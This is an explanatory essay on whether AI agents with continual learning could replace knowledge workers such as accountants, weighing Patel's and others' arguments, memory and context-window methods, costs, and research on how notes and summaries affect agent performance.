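# Could AI systems that learn on the job replace knowledge workers?

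## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Knowledge workers, such as accountants, lawyers, analysts and programmers, mainly handle information and make judgements, usually at a computer. AI systems can already do many of their individual tasks, such as drafting a contract clause or matching one spreadsheet against another, but employers still usually hire a person to fill a whole role. One explanation is that AI systems do not learn a particular company's work as a new employee does over the first weeks. If that is the main obstacle, a system that did learn on the job could fill many knowledge-work roles.

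This claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, which economists call substitution, a system that spends some weeks in a company can fill most of the white-collar roles there, so the company needs fewer people. In the weak form, AI systems do many tasks but people keep their roles, because somebody still has to supply the background, combine the pieces and take responsibility for the result. The weak form could change how nearly all office workers spend the day, even if the strong form didn't hold for a single role.

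### Where the idea came from

The best-known name for the strong form of the claim is the "drop-in remote worker", which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. This AI system would join a company, be onboarded like a new hire, message colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who has not read any of the company's documents or spoken to anyone on the team. A month later the same hire is quite useful. He called this the "onboarding problem" and thought that giving models very long texts to read might solve it. Models would also have to work on a problem for far longer than a few minutes and use a computer as a person does. With all three in place, he expected AI by 2027 to automate, in effect, "all the jobs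 that could be done remotely", though he added that the error bars were large.

A year later, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made learning central to the argument, saying that models could not work as actual employees without it. The usual term for such learning is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. His own business was an example of the weak form. A model could already rewrite his automatic transcripts, though not very well, and he still paid a person to do it. His test for the strong form was whether an AI video editor, six months after being hired, would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would by then. He gave even odds that AI would learn this well, in any white-collar work, by 2032.

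### What an agent is and why it forgets

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers measure the text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers repeatedly adjust the weights during training, using examples. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for lay readers, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change them.

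An agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to carry out an assignment. It might open a spreadsheet, run a calculation, write an email, read the reply and correct the spreadsheet. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and carries out its actions.

The model receives everything specific to the assignment through its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates that to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent that reads invoices and email threads all day can fill the window, and its accuracy falls as the window fills. When space runs short, the harness can have the model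 summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which may drop details.

This is why a deployed model forgets. Suppose somebody tells an agent on Tuesday that a certain supplier always bills a month late. The agent can act on this for the rest of the session because the sentence is in its context window. When the session ends, the window is cleared and the weights haven't changed, so on Wednesday the agent treats the missing invoice as unexpected. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

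There are two places to keep the lesson. The harness can store it as memory: notes, records and procedures that sit outside the weights and that the agent reads again later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* does this with a directory of files that the agent can create, change and delete. Or the developer can put the lesson into the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve over a series of professional assignments, writes both routes as one formula:

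$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness keeps, e for the new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. A chatbot without memory changes neither θ nor s. An agent with a notebook changes only s, as did all 17 combinations of model and harness in the exam, because their weights were frozen. Training that changes θ can overwrite old knowledge, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

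Some people would not call note-taking learning. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, a change in the weights, and compares an agent with notes to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The *Continual Learning Exam* counts both weight changes and notes as learning. This broader definition suits employers better, since they care whether what happened in March makes April's work better. Whether notes can do that for every kind of skill is a factual question that a definition should not settle in advance.

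### An example: the accountant who closes the books

The conditions are easier to see in a hypothetical job, that of an accountant who closes the monthly books of a 300-person company. At the end of each month, the accountant checks the ledger, the company's record of its transactions, against bank statements and invoices and enters estimates for costs not yet billed. The accountant then explains where spending differed from the budget and gives the finance chief a set of accounts. The role costs the company $120,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work, or about $67 an hour.

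A qualified accountant arrives with the general skill. In the first six weeks this one also learns things that no manual contains:

- The freight company invoices three weeks late, so every close needs an estimate, and the dispatcher's private spreadsheet gives a better one than last month's bill.
- The largest customer pays under its parent company's name, often two invoices in one transfer, less a bank fee.
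- Two ledger accounts have almost the same name because of an old change of software. The system accepts entries in both. Nobody should use the older one.
- Written policy asks for an explanation when spending misses the budget by more than $10,000. The finance chief in fact asks about travel from $3,000 up, and never about rent.
- A difference of $1,140 in one account goes back years and the auditors have accepted it. Any other difference there is a real error.
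- The head of sales does not answer email in the last week of a quarter but does pick up the phone.
- "Nearly done", from the warehouse, means two more days.

All of this is company context, meaning what someone must know about a particular firm to do a job there, including its people, systems, history, rules and preferences. An agent with access to old email might find the late freight invoices on its own. What warehouse staff mean by "nearly done" is tacit knowledge, which workers use but have not written down, so an agent would have to learn it through experience or be told. In six weeks, the accountant also sees only one or two monthly closes, and so learns most of this from one or two examples and a few corrections.

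### Tasks, jobs, occupations and total employment

People arguing about AI and work can easily confuse tasks, jobs, occupations and total employment, but a finding about one does not establish the same thing about the next. A task is a single piece of work, such as matching the bank statement to the ledger. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for one employer, here the whole monthly close and the phone calls. An occupation is everyone who does the same kind of job, such as all company accountants. Total employment counts everyone in work, whatever they do.

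The most cited estimates are of individual tasks' exposure to AI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 2023 paper led by OpenAI researchers, which estimated that 80 percent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks "exposed" to language models, and 19 percent have at least half. A task counts as exposed if a tool built on a language model would cut the time it takes a worker by half or more without lowering quality. These estimates therefore describe the weak form of the claim, in which AI makes workers faster. The 2023 paper warned that its analysis would largely fail if jobs do not really break down into tasks. The scores are also less reliable than their popularity suggests. *AI Exposure Scores* reports that when other researchers applied the same scoring rules with three newer models as judges, average exposure diverged 3.6-fold.

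The economist Alex Imas objects in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that adding up exposed tasks to estimate the effect on a job assumes that automating one task leaves the others unchanged. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models the opposite case, in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the product. Suppose the monthly accounting close has 20 steps and an agent gets each right 98 percent of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, all 20 steps come out right in about 67 percent of months (0.98 to the 20th power), so roughly four closes a year contain a mistake. An agent can therefore be excellent at every task and still be unfit to do the job alone. In the same model, automation also gives the accountant more time for the remaining tasks. The accountant may then do those tasks better, which can make the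 accountant more worth keeping.

The link between job and occupation is just as loose. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of software taking over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping, which leaves them with exceptions, problem-solving and clients. Fewer people qualify for that work, so wages can rise while employment falls. If the software took over the most expert part of the job instead, wages could fall while employment rises. Both patterns have occurred in the past. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes research by the economist David Autor on how occupations changed between 1977 and 2018: 64.5 percent of the tasks that disappeared were routine, and 75.6 percent of the new ones were abstract. Losing routine tasks lowered pay in some occupations and raised it in others. McKay (2026) reports in *How much of your job will AI take over?*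 that wages rise on average in occupations with automated tasks, but some workers also switch occupation, so the average may not describe the same people before and after.

Total employment is an even less direct measure of replacement. Automation moves tasks from workers to machines, but new kinds of work also create jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) gives app developers and drone pilots as examples. An occupation can therefore shrink while total employment holds steady, so steady national employment doesn't prove that AI has failed to replace accountants.

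### Seven conditions

The strong form of the claim requires a system to meet six conditions in a given role. A seventh condition concerns how many roles it meets them in.

1. It learns the job. By the third close it works better than at the first, because of what happened in the first two, and it has not become worse at anything else.
2. It sustains long work. A close runs over several days, with many steps and with waits for other people.
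3. It meets the employer's standard, meaning that the finance chief would accept the accounts in place of the accountant's.
4. It costs less than the worker. The figure to beat is $67 for each hour of the accountant's work that it replaces, and the time people spend checking it counts as a cost.
5. The company can trust it with bank details and salaries, and can trust it not to learn the wrong thing from a mistaken colleague or a forged invoice.
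6. It fits into the company. It has the logins it needs, somebody answers its questions, and somebody signs the accounts.
7. All this holds in enough roles to matter.

The weak form of the claim requires much less. If the agent only matches lines on a bank statement, the accountant still supplies the context, notices odd results and takes responsibility for the work. Aschenbrenner's three ingredients cover learning the job, sustaining long work and using ordinary software, which is part of fitting in, but they don't cover cost or trust.

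AI can replace the worker in a role only if the role meets all of the first six conditions, so their rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds in 90 percent of the roles that passed the ones before it. Then 53 percent of roles meet all six. At 80 percent each, only 26 percent do. For most roles to pass, the six rates have to average about 89 percent. A single low rate can keep the share small even when the others are high. If five of the rates are 95 percent and the rate for trust is 30 percent, only 23 percent of roles pass, and further progress in learning could barely raise that share.

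Multiplying these rates is easy to misuse. Each rate has to be the share of roles that meet a condition among those that met the earlier ones, and these shares may be high because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A system that has really learned an accountant's job will probably also produce better accounts and need less checking, which lowers its cost. If each of the six conditions holds in 80 percent of roles, and these are the same roles each time, then 80 percent of roles meet all six, but multiplying the six rates of 80 percent gives only 26 percent. Some conditions conflict. Longer computation may improve the accounts but raise the bill, and a system that keeps changing is no longer quite the one that somebody tested. Anyone can also make a claim look hopeless by splitting it into enough conditions and giving each a modest probability. The list is more useful for finding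 the weakest condition in a particular role than for producing a single probability.

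## Why learning on the job is thought to be what AI workers lack

Learning the job has drawn more debate than any of the other conditions, largely because of two essays by Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge obstacle to useful AI workers. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he explained why he did not expect more training, the AI companies' usual remedy, to remove that obstacle.

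### Patel's argument

Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they can build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, more than because of their raw intelligence. His own editors became very good by noticing small things about the audience and his taste, and nobody had to design exercises for them.

His next premise, based on his own attempts, is that models do not improve like this. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building podcast tools on top of language models, to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips for social media and write essays with him. These short, self-contained text tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rated the models five out of ten. When he co-wrote an essay, the model's suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs. It began to make good ones after he rewrote a paragraph from scratch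 and showed it his version, but it lost all of that understanding when the session ended.

Patel found that written instructions did not make up for AI models' inability to learn on the job. He compares using such instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and having the next one play from notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He found automatic session summaries just as brittle. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

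That leaves training, for which the December essay gives an example. Over dinner, a biologist told Patel and an AI researcher about looking at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. The researcher called this a textbook problem that one could easily train a model to solve. Patel thinks this overlooks the problem, because the training would cover only macrophages on slides prepared the way this laboratory prepares them, and the biologist's next small task would need another round. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. They learn from a remark, or from seeing how something turned out, and apply the lesson to the next case. A job requires perhaps a hundred such judgements a day, which change daily, so he concludes that no fixed set of skills can automate even a single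 job.

The evidence comes from one small media business using the models of early 2025 on tasks judged by taste, and it includes no measurements. The essay-writing episode is better evidence than the rest, since the same model with the same weights was poor before the feedback and useful after it. But the episode also weakens part of his case, because text alone was enough to teach the model his preferences, even though the model didn't retain them.

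Another possible explanation for the missing AI workers is that companies adopt new technology slowly. Patel considers this an excuse. He says that skilled immigrants start work in a new economy at once, and that an AI with a person's abilities would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's message archive in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that slow adoption makes sense if agents are good but not yet reliable. The reader added that Claude Code took serious engineering, and that the same model would be much less useful for programming in a chat window. Other occupations may still lack similar software, which would explain part of what looks like an inability to learn.

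### If progress stopped

Patel was responding to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who had been guests on his podcast. Bricken argued that even if AI progress stopped completely, white-collar tasks would be automated within five years, because the work is so valuable and data on it is easy enough to collect. Patel countered that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, because models would still be unable to build up context.

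Bricken spoke of tasks, while Patel spoke of employment, so their forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Patel gave no calculation for his figure. Losing just under a quarter of white-collar jobs would still be an upheaval. Nobody can now check either forecast, because both were about what would happen if AI progress stopped, and it continued. They do disagree about whether data collected in advance can replace experience in a particular workplace.

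### What copies could learn together

Patel is doubtful about the next few years but expects a great deal from AI after that. Each new hire has to learn a job from the beginning, but copies of a model could merge what each had learned, so that in effect one AI would be learning every job in the economy. He thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with no further advance in its design. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested to him that agents could do jobs and then send what they had learned back to a central model, which would train on the whole batch.

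Learning on the job is economically attractive because a lesson has to be paid for only once, and every copy of the AI can then use it. An accountant handles 12 monthly closes a year, while a thousand copies of an agent at a thousand companies would handle 12,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, argued in reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the number of copies could make up for slow learning. Even if models need 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies can gather it in less time than the person would need to learn the same thing. With 10,000 copies, it would take a tenth of the time.

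Pooling works only for experience that the copies have in common. Kokotajlo's own exception is winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. A company's monthly close is a more ordinary exception. Duplicate invoices look much the same everywhere, so a thousand copies would soon learn to spot them. But only one company has this finance chief and this old difference of $1,140, and it closes its books 12 times a year. An agent that needed 1,000 closes to learn what the accountant learns from one would take about 83 years. Pooling could make the agent an excellent accountant in general without teaching it what is particular to each company. Confidentiality also limits what it may carry from one company to another.

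Patel himself expects each further copy to add less. The first 1,000 consultant agents would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the others had missed. He suspects a power law, in which every doubling of the number of copies removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. He gives no figures, but suppose that the errors left after N copies have worked are

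$$E(N) = E(1) \times N^{-0.3}$$

With 1,000 copies, about 13 percent of the original errors remain. Doubling to 2,000 copies lowers this by only 2 percentage points, and a million copies lower it to 1.6 percent.

On these assumptions, adding copies in the same job can raise ability quickly only for a while, so the path from pooled experience to superintelligence looks less direct than the June essay suggests. Large economic effects remain possible, because a copy that enters an occupation new to agents still learns a lot, and every copy can use what the others have learned. Greenblatt adds that these effects would arrive more slowly if learning from few examples took a lot of computing power.

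Another reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thinks returns diminish much later in many jobs, because those jobs involve many rare situations that matter. The reader expects that in AI research even the billionth copy would come across something important and new. Pooling what the copies learn would then stay valuable, but agents would also keep meeting situations none of them had seen before, which is when an employer most wants an experienced person.

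### Whether learning is the real bottleneck

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that something other than a lack of learning on the job holds AI back in most useful tasks. In programming, the agents of mid-2025 could not match a person who had three hours, usually because they got confused or handled multi-step work badly. Nobody learns much about a company in three hours, so a lack of learning can hardly explain that gap. Greenblatt accepted that it might explain the trouble with podcast work, but he thought that simple fine-tuning would probably help there and that nobody had yet made fine-tuning easy to use.

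Models have since become far more capable, but Patel still makes the same complaint. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recounts that OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize each. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6, OpenAI's model, could solve such problems but "can't be my video editor". A lack of raw intelligence is a poor explanation for this, and a lack of learning is a better one, but there are other possible explanations. Editing also takes an eye for pictures and timing, and nobody can check an edit the way a mathematician can check a proof.

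Greenblatt also disputes how deep the gap is. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training shifts its weights towards those that score well. Patel had dismissed this as nothing like the way people learn at work, but Greenblatt thinks people do something similar. They notice that a piece of work went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and they adjust. Models judge their own work less reliably and need many more examples for each adjustment, but he sees both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. On this view, no breakthrough is needed. The accountant's job is still a hard case for this view, because a company closes its books only once a month, which gives a model few examples to learn from.

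### Whether a good memory would be enough

Some people think AI systems could learn on the job without any change to their weights. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects larger versions of today's systems to end up "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Kokotajlo imagines agents that keep notes and work out unfamiliar situations as they go. Patel himself laid out this argument in a June 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He wrote that people often say a new employee needs six months or more to be worth the cost, so perhaps six months of experience could simply go into the context window.

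Six months of the accountant's work, or 900 hours, would not fit in a current context window. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which take 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. If the accountant spends a third of the time reading, that reading would fill nearly six windows, before counting phone calls or anything the accountant writes. Patel asks why windows could not become arbitrarily large with a few more years of progress.

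Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasts, doubts that context length is the main difficulty. He thought very long contexts that work with little loss of quality were likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, but he doesn't equate them with a solution to what he calls the "first day on the job" problem. He thinks that becoming good at the obscure skills a particular job demands would take reinforcement learning aimed at those skills. The first products sold as continual learning might therefore bring in only modest extra revenue.

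The answer probably depends on the kind of lesson. Each thing in the earlier list of what the accountant learned fits in a sentence or two, so it is easy to store once somebody has worked it out. It is harder to notice, in the middle of other work, that the warehouse staff have said "nearly done" three times and been two days late each time, and to judge that this is worth writing down. An agent with a good memory and good judgement about what to keep could learn most of the accountant's job. A video editor's sense of pacing is different, because no set of sentences captures it.

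Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised a more general objection in August 2025, when he said his company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, was much less hopeful in a January 2026 Transformer article. He said that to learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve and absorb the result without overwriting what it knew. According to the article, nobody had demonstrated this. Amodei may still be right for many employers, because they could settle for much less than Liu described.

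### Training the skills in beforehand

AI companies are also spending heavily on an alternative, paying professionals to teach their jobs to models before deployment. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) puts the whole industry at $10 billion and describes what it sells. A data company divides the economy into ever finer specialities, such as debt-financed takeovers of foreign companies, and hires an expert in each. The expert designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets, an assignment and criteria for success. AI developers buy these environments by the thousand and have their models practise in them.

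Patel takes this spending as a sign that models will not soon learn on the job, since developers would not then need to train them on Excel in advance. But a developer might pay for this training even if its models learned well, because teaching a common skill once costs less than having every copy learn it again at every company. Patel concedes this for web browsers and other standard tools. One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that practice in enough different environments might teach models how to learn. Researchers could test this by checking whether models with more varied practice pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training.

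How much work training in advance can cover depends on how many employers need the same skill. Suppose a training environment for one part of the monthly close costs $50,000 to build. If 10,000 companies do that part the same way, the cost is $5 per company. If only one company does it that way, the full $50,000 goes toward teaching something an accountant could learn from a single remark. Training in advance therefore suits work such as matching bank lines, estimating unbilled costs and using common accounting software, but not learning about the finance chief's interest in travel spending, which no outside expert knows about and which may change next month.

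A large bank might pay for a model trained further on its own procedures, but a 300-person company would not. That could change, because AI agents are starting to speed up the building of training environments. An agent that could turn the day's corrections into practice exercises overnight would in effect be learning on the job. Patel considered this in June 2025 and thought it sounded really hard.

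### A test case from the White House

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to the start of 2017. In October 2026 he said that if he had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would regretfully choose the AI. After much criticism, he went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), estimating that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of about 35 had done.

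As a junior member of the same council in the 1990s, Furman wrote short analyses and memos on economic data, drafted reports and helped with speeches. He believes AI could easily do 95 percent of that job. The rest was going on trips with the council's chair, Joseph Stiglitz, and doing things like finding him a new tie after a spill. Furman's later job as chair was mostly meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and making speeches. He thinks AI cannot do these things.

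Furman separates the two jobs by the kind of work they involve, not by experience. He thinks AI could replace some economists with decades of experience, because they mainly analyse and write at a computer. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, are probably safer because they run meetings and build coalitions. Furman says AI could have done his own junior work if it had been guided by Stiglitz and other senior people, whose experience would have supplied the context that Patel says models lack. The Council of Economic Advisers also suits AI unusually well because most of its staff are not permanent government employees and many are professors on leave, so it already relies on people who arrive with general skills and soon move on.

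Patel's argument does not easily explain the cut from 35 people to ten, or about 70 percent, because no agent in Furman's account learns on the job or fills a whole role. An employer can gather the work that needs people into fewer jobs and give agents the rest. Where a few people can supply the context for a lot of work, agents can replace workers without learning on the job. Learning matters more in a job like the accountant's, where the person who knows the company also does the work.

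Furman's view is a former chair's judgement, and nobody has tested it. One critic, Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under President Biden, calls the work "highly bespoke", because the White House wants to know how today's inflation figures fit the president's agenda and the day's trip to Iowa (Irwin, 2026, *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*). This is company context that changes daily. Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools at two federal offices, said the offices needed more economists afterwards, because faster research led to more demand for it. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, pointed out that Furman's staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and found a research institute. If agents do the junior work, the Council may in time run short of senior people who know enough to guide the agents.

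### How the dated predictions have fared

Several people in this debate gave dates. By early December 2026 their predictions stood as follows.

| Prediction | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken, 2025: by the end of 2026, reliable agents that can do a person's taxes from receipts to filing | A few weeks remain. In late November Patel still rated AI below people at almost everything. |
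| Patel, June 2025: even odds of an agent doing a small business's taxes by 2028 | Open. |
| Douglas, quoted by Transformer: continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not borne out so far. The agents in the *Continual Learning Exam* still relied on notes, and Patel still reports a lack of basic learning abilities. |
| Patel, December 2025: in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, with human-level learning perhaps 5 to 10 years further off | The first part depends on whether agents that keep notes between sessions count. The second is open. |
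| Nesov: very long context with little loss of quality in 2026 or 2027 | Open. Claude models still lose accuracy as the window fills. |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025: even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028 | Open. He now expects superintelligence in 2027. |
| Patel, June 2025: even odds of learning as well as a person in any white-collar job by 2032 | Open. He now expects superintelligence by 2030. |

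Patel's business still has an editor, although AI agents have taken over some tasks. According to a sponsor's advertisement that accompanies Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, an agent matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to when the editor posts a rough cut. An advertisement is weak evidence of how well the agent does this.

Patel has changed his forecast more than his view of what AI lacks. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers who couldn't learn as a child does would work out how to build a system that could. By November 2026, he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thought the work of these automated researchers would then produce systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Kokotajlo had put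 much the same argument to him in June 2025. Patel says the speed of progress in mathematics helped change his mind. He also cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled within a year, probably mostly because of AI.

He still thinks today's models are limited by the learning abilities they lack, so his shorter forecast depends on AI research removing that limit quickly. Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how likely this is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent. Erdil puts it at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

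## How an AI system can take in a company's context

An agent that learns at work needs somewhere to keep what it has learned. In the formula from the *Continual Learning Exam*, experience (e) can change the model's weights (θ), the state the harness stores outside the weights (s), or both. This experience can include a record of the agent's actions, their results and any corrections.

Suppose the finance chief sends back April's accounts because they do not explain a $4,000 overspend on travel. The rejection and the record of the agent's work make up e. If the agent writes down that the chief wants any travel overspend of $3,000 or more explained, s changes and θ does not. If a developer trains the model on the corrected accounts, θ changes. The formula does not guarantee that either update is an improvement, because the update procedure, U, can produce a wrong lesson from experience.

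Full records, written notes and searchable files are part of s. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change θ. Test-time training changes some weights while the model reads, but most designs discard those changes when the text ends, so it works more like a temporary s.

### Keeping full records in the context window

The simplest method is to save everything and show it to the model again. Before each assignment, the harness puts earlier emails, invoices and conversations into the context window. Nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter.

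This works very well for looking up exact facts, until the window is full. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, many of them almost alike. It answered every question correctly, even with its window 97.5 percent full. At 8,000 facts, the text no longer fit and the request failed. GPT-4o, an older model, answered none of the questions correctly at 3,000 facts.

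Each of those facts had a unique label, which makes the test easier than much office work. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out that on other tests, models still fail to use information that is in the context window. An agent with the full records would probably find the amount on a particular invoice, but it might well fail to connect three warehouse emails, sent weeks apart, with three late deliveries.

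Rereading also costs money. Suppose the accountant's work produces 100,000 tokens a day, about twice the reading rate assumed earlier, to allow for phone calls and the agent's own writing. That adds up to 3 million tokens over six weeks, or 30 working days. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens, so one full reading costs $24. Twenty readings a day cost $480, compared with about $536 for the accountant's eight hours. The agent's output costs extra, at $40 per million tokens.

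This calculation needs two corrections. First, the six weeks of records total 3 million tokens, but the window holds only one million, which ten days of records would fill. The agent would have to read the records in at least four parts to leave room to work, and it could miss connections between parts.

The other correction is a large discount for repeated text. The provider can store the text in processed form, called a cache, and charge only $0.20 per million tokens each time the model rereads it. But storing the text costs more than an ordinary reading. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $16 for an hour. The saving therefore depends on how far apart the readings are. The table assumes twenty readings spread evenly over eight hours, or one every 24 minutes.

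| What the agent reads twenty times a day | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| 3 million tokens, no cache | $480 |
| 3 million tokens, one-hour cache that stays active all day after one payment | about $59 |
| 3 million tokens, one-hour cache that the company pays for again every hour | about $391 |
| 3 million tokens, five-minute cache that expires before each reading | $600 |
| 20,000 tokens of notes, no cache | $3.20 |

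Twenty readings is also a low guess, because the model processes its whole context again at every step. If an agent took 500 steps in a day, cached readings of the full records would cost $300. Switching from Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most knowledge work, would not reduce that cost. Opus 5.5's ordinary input price is half that of Fable 5.2, but its cached readings cost the same. Full records are affordable for a few days of work on one problem, but they are expensive as a permanent memory of a job and outgrow the context window in two weeks.

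### What summaries lose

The cheap option in the table depends on reducing 3 million tokens to 20,000, a ratio of 150 to 1. Two experiments measured the losses from much smaller reductions.

Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length. Claude could then answer 40 percent of questions about the facts. For the other 60 percent, it replied that it did not have the information, and it invented nothing. An employer could accept these gaps, because an agent that detects that it has lost a detail can look it up.

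The loss of rules was harder to notice. The researchers placed 20 unusual project rules in a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where three is normal, and then compressed the conversation repeatedly. The share of rules that survived was 91 percent after one round, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three. The model kept working with no sign of uncertainty and broke the rules it had lost. Nobody asks about a forgotten rule, so there is no "I don't know" answer to reveal the loss.

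In the accountant's job, the agent would fall back on normal practice or written rules. It would follow company policy and explain travel spending only above $10,000. The accounts would look reasonable, so the finance chief would have to notice that something was missing.

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, found larger losses when they tested a small open model on ten simulated programming projects. With the full conversation in its context window, the model answered 90.1 percent of questions about it correctly. The researchers then summarized the conversation to a sixth of its length and added about 60,000 tokens of new work, as happens in a real project. Accuracy fell to 43.2 percent after this first round and to 36.8 percent after two more, with most of the loss coming from the first summary.

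The ratio of 150 to 1 makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the accountant's 3 million tokens are invoices and ledger entries, which stay in the company's own systems whether or not the agent remembers them. The seven lessons listed earlier take up only a few hundred tokens, so 20,000 tokens of notes have ample room for lessons like these. But the agent has to pick them out before a summary drops them, and then exempt them from later summarizing.

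### Notes and procedures

With written memory, an agent reviews its work after an assignment, chooses what would help next time, and saves it in a note that a later session can find. A note may hold a fact ("the freight company invoices three weeks late") or a procedure, often called a skill, which sets out steps or contains a small program. For the monthly close, a skill might match bank payments to invoices and allow for the bank fee.

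*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) measured how much such notes help an agent that serves simulated bank customers. The agent handled each of 97 tasks four times, each time in a new conversation, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it wrote one rule about what to do in a particular situation. One version of the agent found out only whether it had succeeded, while another also received the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

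With the open model Mistral Large, the average success rate was 6.4 percent without notes. With notes, it rose to 10.3 percent when the agent learned only the verdict, and to 17 percent when it received corrections. Notes from corrections also raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

These results are close to a best case. The researchers work for a company that makes memory software, the feedback was always right, and the agent repeated the same tasks, though they were worded differently each time. Even so, after Mistral Large had succeeded at a task with the help of stored corrections, it succeeded on the next attempt only 65 percent of the time.

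A more serious failure is storing the wrong lesson. Suppose a strike halves deliveries in March, so the agent's freight estimate is double the actual figure. The agent might write "halve the freight estimate" in its notes and then, relying on that note, confidently underestimate freight every month after the strike ends. The agent can also misapply a correct rule, for example by applying what it knows about the freight company to a courier with a similar name.

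Tablan and colleagues built in some protection against this. The agent could not save anything until the conversation ended, so that a confident mistake did not become a rule partway through. After a failure with no explanation, it could record only what to avoid, because the failure did not show what would have been right. A company could also have the agent record who taught it each rule and when, so that people can trace bad rules.

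An advantage of notes is that other models can read them. Mistral Large reached 28.9 percent with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17 percent with its own. Claude also gained from Mistral's notes, though less. An employer could therefore replace the model without losing what the old one had learned. Much of the difficulty also seems to lie in writing good notes, since Mistral did better with Claude's than with its own.

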